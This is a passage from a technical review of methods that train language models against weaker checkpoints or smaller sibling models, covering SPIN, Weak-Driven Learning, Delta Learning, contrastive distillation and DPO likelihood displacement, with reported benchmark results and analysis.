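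Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, found something similar with a different set of prompts. They replaced the full solution (about 657 tokens) with a description of the problem type (18 tokens on average). Qwen3-4B averaged 60.3% on the same three competitions before training. Its best scores after training averaged 63.4% with the full solution, 63.6% with the bare answer and 64.6% with the description. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, did best with the full solution, but only by 0.3 points over the description. In all these runs the teacher was in thinking mode and the student was not, which may account for part of every gain. Ichihara and colleagues found that with this mismatch their 1.7B student improved even when the teacher's prompt contained only the problem.

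## What can a model learn from its earlier checkpoints and smaller siblings?

An earlier checkpoint or a smaller model from the same family is weak without any deliberate damage. In image generation, such models worked well as guides where artificially damaged ones failed. They are easy to obtain, because training runs save checkpoints anyway and most open model families come in several sizes.

### Training next to a weak model

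The idea is older than chatbots. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the sentences share many words, the answer is usually "follows", so a model can score well by looking for shared words. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a simple model that could use only shortcuts like this. They then froze it and trained a main model with the two sets of predictions multiplied together:

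$$\hat p(c) \;\propto\; p_{\text{main}}(c)\;p_{\text{weak}}(c)$$

The loss applies to the product, but only the main model learns, and it makes predictions alone after training.

Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each 50%. If the weak model gives the right label 95%, the product does too, and the gradient on the main model's logit for that label has size 0.05 instead of the usual 0.5. If the weak model gives the right label only 5%, the gradient has size 0.95. An example that the shortcut gets wrong therefore counts 19 times as much as one that it gets right.

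When the product fits the data perfectly, the main model's own predictions are proportional to $p_{\text{true}}/p_{\text{weak}}$. Multiplying by the weak model during training therefore has the same effect as dividing by it afterwards, as contrastive decoding does. Suppose "follows" is right for 80% of pairs with many shared words. If the weak model also predicts 80%, the main model learns no preference from shared words, as intended. If the weak model is overconfident and predicts 90%, the main model gives "follows" only 31%, because it has learned to treat shared words as evidence against "follows".

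Clark and colleagues saw this overcorrection in a test with three labels and an artificial cue. On examples where the cue was random, the main model gave the cued label an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would have given it 33.3%. Letting the main model set how much it relied on the weak one for each example raised the average to 34.5%.

In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), Sanh, Wolf and colleagues removed the need to know the shortcut in advance. They trained a weak model, a BERT with 4 million parameters, on the same data as the 110-million-parameter main model. They read 1,000 examples that the weak model got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted "contradicts" in 46% of them, nearly always because the second sentence contained a negative word such as "not".

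The table shows scores before and after this kind of training. HANS contains only sentence pairs that share words, and Adversarial SQuAD adds misleading sentences to reading-comprehension passages.

| Weak model | Misleading test | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap features (Clark and colleagues) | HANS: 62.4 → 67.9 | MNLI: 84.2 → 83.0 |
| Word-matching search (Clark and colleagues) | Adversarial SQuAD: 42.5 → 51.8 | SQuAD: 80.6 → 75.9 |
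| Small BERT (Sanh and colleagues) | HANS, "does not follow": 26.7 → 56.4 | MNLI: 84.5 → 81.4 |

The SQuAD gain is probably somewhat inflated, because Clark and colleagues chose one setting using the misleading test itself. The HANS gain in the last row came with a drop in accuracy, from 98.1% to 81.1%, on HANS pairs whose second sentence follows from the first.

The weak model must not be too good, because one that has learned much of the real task keeps the main model from learning that part. When Sanh and colleagues used a weak model with 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the HANS pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, but 3% on those where it does and 28% on MNLI.

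### Preferring the dataset's answers to the last checkpoint's

SPIN applies a similar comparison to whole answers. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) started with a supervised fine-tuned model. They had it answer the prompts in its training set, then trained it with a DPO-like loss to prefer the dataset's answers to its own. The new model generated the rejected answers for the next round.

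At the first update of each round, the rejected answers are the model's own samples, so lowering their probability has no effect on average. The first step is therefore ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's answers, with a smaller step size. The two methods differ later, when the loss gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well.

SPIN stops when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. Either answer in a pair is then equally likely to have come from the dataset, so the updates cancel. Supervised fine-tuning has the same endpoint. Unlike training a full model against a weakened copy, SPIN provides no training signal for going beyond the data.

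It may not settle there, though. By the formula for DPO's target, each round of ideal training multiplies the log-difference between the model and the dataset by $1 - 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ the model matches the dataset after one round, but with $\beta$ below 0.5 it overshoots by more each round. Real runs stop well short of the ideal target, which probably keeps them stable.

Chen, Deng and colleagues used 50,000 prompts to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a standard set of tests from 58.14 to 63.16, whereas further supervised fine-tuning left the average about the same or lowered it. They describe the chosen answers as human, but in one example, about commuting in Southampton, the chosen answer begins "I don't have access to current data", which sounds like a chatbot. The rejected answer gives precise percentages that the model may have invented. Training on this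 pair could teach the model to admit when it lacks data, or only to repeat a stock phrase.

Later comparisons were mixed. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one round of SPIN lowered a model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 8.7% to 5.6%, and a second round raised it only to 7.1%.

### Rejected answers from the past

Wang, Wang and colleagues tried to fix a problem with a different method, self-rewarding training, which uses no dataset answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, grades them itself and trains with DPO on the best and the worst. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too. Over four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B, the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became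 more similar, which makes DPO's updates smaller because the gradients for similar answers largely cancel.

Their method takes rejected answers from the past and chosen answers from the future:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers, and the current model grades all of them.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one, and the worst of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
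3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If its best answer gets a higher grade than the chosen one, it replaces it.
4. The current model trains on the improved pairs, and the temporary model is no longer needed.

Two rounds of this method take about as much computation as four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. With it, Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.69% for the ordinary method. On TruthfulQA, which doesn't measure a judge's preference, the method beat the best self-rewarding model by 2.66 points.

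Part of the wider gap must come from choosing the worst of 14 answers instead of seven. Using a fixed past model also carries a risk that grows with each round. As the current model moves further from it, every change counts more in the comparison, including accidental changes of style from earlier rounds. The grading step limits this risk only if the model's own grades are not biased by the same changes.

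### Weak-Driven Learning

*Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also trains two models side by side, but on next-token prediction. Supervised fine-tuning eventually makes most wrong tokens so unlikely that they produce almost no gradient. An earlier checkpoint still gives some of them a substantial probability, so mixing in its predictions restores the gradient from those tokens.

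The base model first goes through one epoch of fine-tuning. The result is the strong model, and the base model becomes the weak one. For each token in the second epoch, the method mixes their logits,

$$z_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,z_{\text{strong}} + (1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{weak}},$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$, and applies the usual loss for predicting the correct token to the mixture. Only the strong model remains in use after training.

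Suppose a position has one right token and one wrong token. The strong model's logit is 5 higher for the right token than for the wrong one, so it gives the wrong token a probability of 0.007. The weak model's logit is only 1 higher. The mixture averages these margins to 3 and gives the wrong token a probability of 0.047, about seven times what the strong model gives it. Since the strong model supplies half of the mixture, it receives half of the gradient, which is still about 3.5 times what it would receive in ordinary fine-tuning.

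Contrastive decoding subtracts the weak model's logits, whereas this method adds them. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the addition happens only during training. If the weak model stays frozen and the mixture fits the data perfectly, the strong model alone must satisfy

$$p_{\text{strong}} \;\propto\; p_{\text{data}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_{\text{weak}}}\right)^{(1-\lambda)/\lambda}$$

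This is the usual contrastive target, with the data replacing the full model and an exponent of 1 when $\lambda = 0.5$. The strong model has to overshoot to compensate for the weak model.

The method also selects training examples. It measures the average entropy $H$ of each model's predictions on every example and samples examples in proportion to

$$0.1\,[H_{\text{weak}} - H_{\text{strong}}]_+ + 0.8\,H_{\text{strong}} + 0.1\,[H_{\text{strong}} - H_{\text{weak}}]_+$$

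where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The first term favours examples on which fine-tuning has made the model more certain, and the last favours those on which it has become less certain. The middle term has by far the largest coefficient, so the selection depends mainly on what the strong model still finds hard. Removing duplicates from the sample shortens the second epoch from 218 steps to 123.

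The table gives average accuracy after two epochs in total. The best rival is the strongest of four other methods, including SPIN.

| Model | Maths: fine-tuning | Best rival | Weak-driven | Code: fine-tuning | Best rival | Weak-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.2 | 66.6 | 69.1 | 48.5 | 51.5 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 66.9 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 53.8 | 55.0 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.4 | 55.1 | 56.3 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
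| Gemma-3-4B-PT | 49.7 | 52.1 | 54.1 | 26.4 | 28.1 | 30.3 |

The gains over fine-tuning reach 5.9 points in maths and 4.4 in code. The lead over the best rival is 1.2 to 2.5 points, but these results come from single runs, and scores can differ by about that much between runs. When Chen, Li and colleagues repeated the maths training three times for Qwen3-4B at the same $\lambda$, the average on six of the seven tests was 74.4, compared with 72.4 on the same six in the main run.

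Both parts of the method contribute. On three maths tests, fine-tuning averaged 54.4, selection alone 56.3, mixing alone 58.2 and the two together 59.9. As expected, the gain shrinks when the weak model has little weight. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the average on six tests was 67.6, compared with 67.0 for fine-tuning.

It is less clear whether the weak model's mistakes cause the improvement. The training algorithm updates both models. With the weak model frozen, as the formula above assumes, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 65.8% at the start of the second epoch to 63.2% at the end. With both models learning, it ended at 68.8%. When both can change, the data determine only the mixture, and the strong model no longer has a fixed set of mistakes to overcome.

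The measurements of the trained model don't settle the question either. The average logit of the wrong tokens fell by more than half relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and Chen, Li and colleagues interpret this as the suppression of plausible mistakes. But the average covers the whole vocabulary, and most of those tokens were never plausible. The entropy of the strong model's predictions rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.48, so the predictions did not become more concentrated overall.

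The weak checkpoint also has to differ enough from the strong one. Pairing the checkpoint from step 218 with the one from step 200 cut accuracy to 48.4% on MATH500 and 74.2% on GSM8K. The drop is surprisingly large, since mixing two nearly identical models should do little more than slow fine-tuning.

### Two weak models and a stronger student

SPIN and Weak-Driven Learning need good answers to learn from. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two paired answers, the "delta", even when neither is better than its own.

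The most direct test uses a smaller sibling as the weakened copy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each answered 50,000 prompts, always choosing the most likely next token. The 8B model was then trained with DPO to prefer its own answers over the 3B model's.

| Training of the 8B model | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on its own answers | 62.7 |
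| Its own answers preferred to the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| The 3B model's answers preferred to its own | 63.2 |

The gain is small, but seven of the eight scores rose. Following checkable instructions improved most, by 1.8 points, and school maths improved by 0.5. The test with reversed pairs shows that the gain doesn't come from DPO in general. It doesn't rule out side effects, because reversing the pairs also reverses any difference in style, and in another experiment the same kind of training led to far more bold headings.

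Geng and colleagues then built a full training recipe as an alternative to the one used for Tülu 3, an open model. Tülu 3's developers collected answers from strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to grade them. Geng and colleagues skipped the grading and used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for every chosen answer and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for every rejected one. Both recipes start from the same 8B model, which had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

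| Preference data | Average of 11 tests | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 |
| Tülu 3's graded answers | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 |

Training on the cheap pairs worked as well as training on the expensive ones. However, some of the models that wrote the chosen answers were weaker than the student only on average. Qwen 3B scores 63.1 on MATH, twice the score of the student it helped train, so the student's gain there could come from better answers. GSM8K gives cleaner evidence that a weaker model's answers can help, because Qwen 1.5B scores 66.2 there, almost ten points below the student, and its answers still helped raise the student's score by 3.8 points.

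The starting point also matters: as with LightReasoner, the model that had not yet been through the later stages of training gained more. The 8B model behind Tülu 3 gained 6.2 points, while the finished Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 0.6 from a different set of weak pairs.

Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average difference between the chosen and rejected answers' grades reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered little once it matched that of the student's own. This partly conflicts with *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which found that the quality of the chosen answers limits the final model. Training on the two datasets that ranked the 72B model over the 32B and 14B models made the student worse. In these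 runs the student became less likely to produce either the chosen or the rejected answers. Since even the rejected answers were better than the student's own, training may have suppressed good answers.

Taking the rejected answers from a weaker model has since become common. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites Delta Learning and Olmo 3, a family of open models from 2025, as examples of DPO that does this.

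### When the difference points the right way

Geng and colleagues also prove, in a much simpler setting, that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. The models are logistic regressions that sort points $x$ into two classes. Each model is a vector $\theta$, and its accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of its angle to the true vector $\theta^*$. This cosine is $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the teacher that gives the chosen labels, and $\alpha_r$ for the teacher that gives the rejected labels. The first teacher is better, so $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$.

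Training raises the log-probability of the chosen label and lowers that of the rejected one. When the two labels agree, the updates cancel. On average, the student moves in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

This direction has a positive component along $\theta^*$ however bad both teachers are, because the chosen teacher has more of the truth in it. But $v$ also contains the teachers' errors. The theorem guarantees an improvement if

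$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's unit vector and of $v$ that are perpendicular to the truth. The left side is the useful signal. The right side is large when moving along $v$ would enlarge the student's existing errors. The theorem also requires enough dimensions, large batches, a small learning rate and stopping at the right time, because the student eventually absorbs the teachers' errors if training continues.

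Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so teachers with unrelated errors usually meet the condition. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student has 80% accuracy and its two teachers have 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

The guarantee for random teachers doesn't cover a student that supplies its own chosen labels, since its errors are then the chosen teacher's errors. Putting $\theta_c = \theta_0$ into the condition and simplifying gives

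$$\cos(\theta_r, \theta_0) \;>\; \frac{\alpha_r}{\alpha_0}$$

so the weaker model has to *resemble* the student. For a student with 80% accuracy and a weaker model with 70%, the two must agree on more than 76% of points. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on only 66%, and training would make the student worse. The reason is that moving further along its own vector doesn't change the student's accuracy, while moving away from the weaker model removes some truth along with the errors. That is worth doing only if the weaker model contains enough of the student's own errors, which is the requirement of compatible errors again.

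Language models are far more complicated, but the results so far are consistent with this. Llama's 8B model improved slightly when the weaker model was its sibling, while the Olmo models Ma and Okazaki tested mostly got worse when the weaker models came from other families.

### A weak model beside a strong teacher

Late in 2026, researchers began adding weak models to on-policy distillation, in which a student writes answers and a stronger teacher supplies a target for every token. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a weak teacher to select which tokens to train on. The method, cOPD, considers the student's 16 most likely next tokens. It raises a token's probability if the strong teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does and the weak teacher gives it a lower one. It lowers the probability if both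 comparisons are reversed. Both differences must exceed 0.05, and the method ignores all other tokens.

The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter student. The first column shows how many of 173 competition problems the student solved at least once in 16 attempts, and the second shows its single-attempt accuracy on Omni-Math, a set of olympiad problems.

| Training | Solved in 16 attempts | Omni-Math |
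|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 16.8% |
| Strong teacher only, best version on the 173 problems | 130 | 14.1% |
| cOPD, raising tokens only | 133 | 21.0% |
| cOPD, lowering tokens only | 126 | 26.8% |
| cOPD, both | 134 | 23.8% |

When the weak teacher's tokens were also lowered, the student solved one more of the 173 problems than with raising alone, but it got its best result on Omni-Math. Moving away from a weak model may therefore make single answers more reliable without widening the range of problems the student can solve. The weak teacher also helps choose which tokens to raise, so the middle rows don't fully isolate its contribution.

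Hou and colleagues used an answer key to select the training problems, keeping only those that the weak teacher failed in all eight attempts and the strong teacher solved at least once. Without this filter, cOPD solved 132 problems, compared with 130 for the best strong-teacher version.

The minimum difference of 0.05, like the plausibility cutoff in contrastive decoding, keeps training from raising tokens that are improbable under the strong teacher. A rival method, W2S-OPD, adds the difference between the two teachers' logits to the student's own. On a reading test with Llama models, this raised the first token of a malformed answer from 1.25% under the strong teacher to 71.10% in the training target. The trained student then began its answers in the wrong format, and its score fell from 54.2% to 3.4%. It scored only 34.7% even when Hou and colleagues ignored the formatting. cOPD can't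 raise such a token, because a probability of 1.25% can't exceed the weak teacher's by 0.05.

Hwang and colleagues keep the teacher's signal the same but change which model generates the answers. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student generates them, and the reward for each token is the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, as in on-policy self-distillation. In their method, NP-OPD, a smaller model generates some or all of the answers, and the student learns from the same reward on the smaller model's tokens. The average reward is negative if the smaller model's predictions are closer to the student's than to the teacher's, so training mostly lowers the probability of these tokens. The reward can still be positive where the teacher's predictions match the smaller model's.

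When the small model writes the answers, the student gets more correction on habits that it rarely shows. Suppose a token that skips a necessary step has a probability of 80% under the small model, 10% under the student and 1% under the teacher. The average push on that token's logit is −0.22 when the student writes the answers and −1.66, nearly eight times as strong, when the small model does. The push stops once the student matches the teacher, because the reward is then zero for every token.

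The table gives average accuracy with thinking mode off and the smaller model writing all the answers.

| Student and tests | Before | Student writes | Smaller model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 35.7 | 48.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, code | 12.3 | 27.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 46.8 | 62.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 24.9 | 40.2 | 51.1 |

With thinking mode on, the advantage over ordinary distillation shrank to 2.0 points for the 1.7B student and 1.1 for the 4B student, averaged over 13 tests. Negative Self-Distillation also lost much of its gain in thinking mode, so part of this method's benefit may also come from longer reasoning.

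Using answers from models stronger than the student gave worse results than ordinary distillation, so novelty alone doesn't explain the improvement. Hwang and colleagues also tried doing without a separate model. They made the 1.7B student, in thinking mode, write worse answers in three ways and compared the average scores after training.

| Who writes the training answers | Average of four tests |
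|---|---|
| The student, normally | 42.9 |
| The student, with more random sampling | 43.8 |
| The student, told to reason at elementary-school level | 43.9 |
| The student, with three layers removed | 42.1 |
| A separate 0.6B model | 46.3 |

Training the student against an artificially damaged copy of itself gained a point at most, and using a copy with layers removed made the student worse. Training against a smaller sibling gained 3.4 points, perhaps because the sibling's errors are more compatible with the student's.

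## Does the contrast teach correctness or the handicap's side effects?

Geng and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the side effect was the only thing to learn. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which averages 5.9 bold section headers per answer. They trained it with DPO on pairs of answers with two or three headers, and compared this with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training | Headers per answer |
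|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with three headers | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with nine headers | 24.6 |
| Three headers preferred to two | 81.1 |
| Two headers preferred to three | 1.1 |
| Three headers preferred to three | 6.1 |

A model trained with DPO to prefer answers with three headers over answers with two turned nearly every word into a header. Training it to imitate the same three-header answers instead made it use fewer headers. DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headers changed almost nothing, so DPO doesn't add headers by itself. The model learned to add headers from the difference between the paired answers, and it used far more than any example did.

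The DPO loss doesn't require 81 headers. Its target depends on how much more often an answer appears among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, and answers with four or more headers appear in neither group. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that DPO leaves the probability of such absent answers unchanged, but this can hold only if changing one answer's probability doesn't change the others. In a real network all answers share the same weights, and here the updates that made three headers more likely also made higher header counts more likely.

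Headers, like hedges, are easy to detect, and a model can always add more of them. No single change of habit would correct every wrong answer. If a handicap affects both correctness and a simple feature such as the number of headers, training probably exaggerates the simple feature more than it improves correctness.

Pairs from real models differ in several ways at once. Geng and colleagues read their pairs from Qwen 3B and Qwen 1.5B and found three common differences. The larger model was sometimes right where the smaller was wrong, it gave more detail, and it often wrote out its steps where the smaller model gave only a result. Learning to write out steps could raise a maths score without teaching any maths. Greater length is a less likely explanation for the gains, because the chosen answers were shorter on average (709 tokens against 777). However, the small models sometimes repeated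 themselves until they hit the length limit, so the chosen answers may be longer when those cases are excluded.

Training on these pairs also made the student easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests). Its average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest that it learned this from the pairs, since Qwen 3B scores lower than Qwen 1.5B (57.6 against 71.1). But pairs from Llama models also lowered the student's score, to 82.0, even though the Llama model that wrote the chosen answers resists jailbreaks better than the one that wrote the rejected answers. Tülu 3's graded answers lowered it to 79.1. The prompts shared by all these datasets probably caused part of the fall.

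### Pairs sorted by right and wrong answers

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters that the chosen answer is right. They sorted Nemotron-4B's solutions to 3,500 maths problems into four sets of pairs and trained Nemotron-8B on each set with DPO. Before training, Nemotron-8B averaged about 71.1% on maths.

| Chosen solution | Rejected solution | Maths | Science and theorem questions |
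|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 73.0 | 57.26 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 71.9 | 57.09 |
| Right | Right | between these | 56.72 |
| Wrong | Right | between these | 56.63 |

Training on each set raised the maths score, even the set in which wrong solutions were preferred to right ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness contributes to the gain but isn't the main cause, and that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning.

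The differences are too small to support the second half of that conclusion. For each run, Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint from before training converged, which favours every trained model over the untrained one. If checkpoint scores vary by half a point through chance, the best of five independent scores will beat their average by about 0.6 points, while the smallest gain in the table is 0.8.

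The pairs with two correct solutions are especially hard to interpret, because both solutions came from the same model and Lee and colleagues give no rule for deciding which one to prefer. If the choice was random, the updates should cancel on average and leave the model unchanged. Any gain would then have to come from chance, the choice of checkpoint or some general benefit of preference training.

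Geng and colleagues' controls count against a general benefit, at least for their models. Equal pairs barely changed the number of headers, and preferring the smaller sibling's answers lowered the average score by 0.7 points. Lee and colleagues' reversed pairs raised the average score. One difference is that Lee and colleagues took both solutions from a single model, so reversing the labels didn't teach the student to prefer a weaker model. It may have taught the student to prefer other features of wrong solutions, such as their length. Lee and colleagues don't report length for the four sets.

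Their second line of evidence comes from grading the reasoning itself. Another model, GPT-OSS-120b, scored each solution from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

- whether it used the facts in the problem correctly,
- whether the overall plan suited the problem,
- whether each step followed from the one before (*step coherence*),
- whether the calculations were right, and
- how much of the text was relevant.

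Lee and colleagues always took the rejected solutions from the same 3-billion-parameter model, s1-3B, but took the chosen ones from better and better models. The average gap in step coherence grew from 0.96 to 2.08, and the other four gaps grew too. The student's maths scores hardly changed, but its results in science and programming improved steadily.

They attribute this improvement to the wider gaps. But the chosen solutions also got better in absolute terms. The strongest source, Nemotron-49B, scores 27.7 on a programming test where the student started at 12.1, so the student may have improved just by imitating a better model.

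Finally, they took 16,500 pairs from s1-32B and s1-3B and selected those with the largest gap in each dimension. Training on all the pairs gave 60% accuracy on hard maths problems, and training on 5,000 selected pairs came within 0.65 points of that. Even 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Selecting by step coherence gave the most consistent results.

This is useful for saving computation, but the comparison is with the full set, not with 5,000 random pairs, which might have done as well. The dimensions also overlap. Of the 1,000 pairs with the largest gaps in step coherence, 87% were also among the 1,000 with the largest gaps in planning. Coherence isn't separate from correctness here either. s1-3B solves only 4.8% of AIME 2024 problems and s1-32B solves 55.0%, so many of the least coherent solutions must also have been wrong.

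### Near misses and obvious failures

If the preferred and rejected answers have the same length, tone and structure, the error is nearly the only difference training can pick up. This suggests that the most useful rejected answer closely resembles the preferred one apart from its error.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested this by fine-tuning one copy of Mistral-7B on right answers to school science questions and weakening another by fine-tuning it on wrong answers. To answer a new multiple-choice question, they picked the option with the highest log-ratio between the two copies. Accuracy was 60.0% for the original model, 66.3% for the copy trained on right answers and 81.2% for the contrast. Most of the improvement came when the number of wrong examples rose from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points. Hamdan and Yuret argue that so few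 wrong answers can't contain much science, so the model must already have had the knowledge.

They then varied how plausible the wrong answers were. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", where the right answer is table salt, the three kinds looked like this:

- "salt water", a wrong option from the same question,
- "reduce the energy requirements", from a different science question, and
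- "is playing the piano", from an unrelated test.

The contrast worked better when the wrong answers were more plausible. Unrelated wrong answers still gave about 70%, so a quarter of the gain over the copy trained on right answers didn't depend on plausible errors. A copy trained on unrelated answers probably learns to ignore the question. Subtracting its score would then correct for wording by removing the advantage of phrases that are likely after any question.

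On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the best ending for a short text, the contrast raised accuracy from 83.2% to 96.3%. This is weaker evidence that the contrast teaches correctness, because people wrote HellaSwag's right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the gain may come from recognising machine-written text. All of these results come from choosing between given options, and the method can't easily generate text.

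In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to training pairs for models that read images. They took 30,000 good answers from an existing dataset and had GPT-4o change only the words that matter for the question. For example, "There are four planes visible in the image" became "There are six planes visible in the image". The two answers in a pair differed in length by an average of 3 tokens, compared with 15 to 27 in four earlier datasets, and turning one into the other took 6 word edits instead of 30 to 97.

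LLaVA-1.5-7B gained an average of 2.3 points on ten tests after DPO on these pairs. It gained 1.0 from POVID, whose rejected answers came from GPT-4V and noisy images. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone lowered the average by 1.1, so the gain depends on the contrast. However, half of the gain came from LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a test of open-ended answers graded by an AI judge. Newer models gained less. The two datasets differ in their questions as well as their wording, so the comparison with POVID doesn't isolate the effect of matching.

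Wadhawan and colleagues also tracked how often the model ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one during training. The rate soon reached 100% with POVID's pairs, but rose gradually and stayed lower with their own. They suspect that the model trained on POVID's pairs used length and style as a shortcut. The speed shows that those pairs are easy to tell apart, but not which feature makes them easy. DPO gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly, so easy pairs stop contributing to training. For this reason, *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) also recommends better rejected answers.

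A strong editor, not a weakened copy, wrote these near misses. A copy with a well-chosen handicap might produce them by itself, but the rest of its answer could also differ from the original.

### When the chosen answer loses probability too

DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer along with that of the rejected one, and this problem can get worse when the two answers are similar. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. They consider it harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, but catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

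The paper's simplest experiment trained a model on one prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

The reason lies in how a model computes its logits. Each token $v$ has a vector $W_v$, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the network's internal state. DPO moves the state in the direction $W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$, which changes the logit of any other token $z$ in proportion to

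$$\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how plain it is. "Never" is more negative and less plain than "No". The update then has direction $(-0.5, 1)$, and the table shows the effect of moving four units along it.

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
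| No (chosen) | (1, 1) | +2 | 85% | 24% |
| Never (rejected) | (1.5, 0) | −3 | 10% | 0.02% |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +6 | 5% | 76% |

The model now prefers "No" to "Never" far more strongly than before, so the loss has fallen. But the subtraction largely cancelled the meaning the two words share, and what remained points towards "Yes".

The same thing happened with full answers. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each harmful request in a set, then trained it to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. Training lowered the model's refusal rate on the requests from 74.4% to 33.4%.

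To predict which pairs cause this, they add up the network's internal states over all the tokens of each answer, giving $S^+$ for the chosen answer and $S^-$ for the rejected one, and compute

$$\langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \|S^+\|^2$$

In tests on subsets of ordinary preference data, training on pairs with higher scores lowered the probability of the chosen answers more, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. The number of edits between the two answers didn't predict displacement. Two nearly identical answers score about zero, but if the rejected answer is twice as long and its states point the same way, the score is $\|S^+\|^2$, which can be very large. By this measure, a weakened copy that rambles is therefore riskier than one that makes a small mistake. Near misses aren't safe either, because after Razin and colleagues corrected for length, pairs with two refusals or two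 compliant answers scored highest.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores made refusals rise instead of fall. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the chosen answers also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. If the chosen answers are the model's own samples, this term acts on average as a KL penalty that holds the model near its starting point, so it can limit the damage but doesn't push the model to improve.

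Later work has found displacement in other settings. *DPO-Shift* (2025) measured it on data the model hadn't trained on. *ACPO* (2026) found that in models that read images, the chosen answer briefly gains probability and then steadily loses it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the loss to a few tokens whose probability drops sharply. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that maths is especially vulnerable because few answers are right, so the lost probability can easily go to wrong ones.

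*SLIME* (2026) raises another objection to training hard against near misses. A rejected answer is often fluent and partly correct, so making all of it less likely can also suppress good grammar and valid reasoning. To prevent this, *SLIME* adds a penalty when a token in the rejected answer becomes too unlikely.

### Which answer in the pair matters more?

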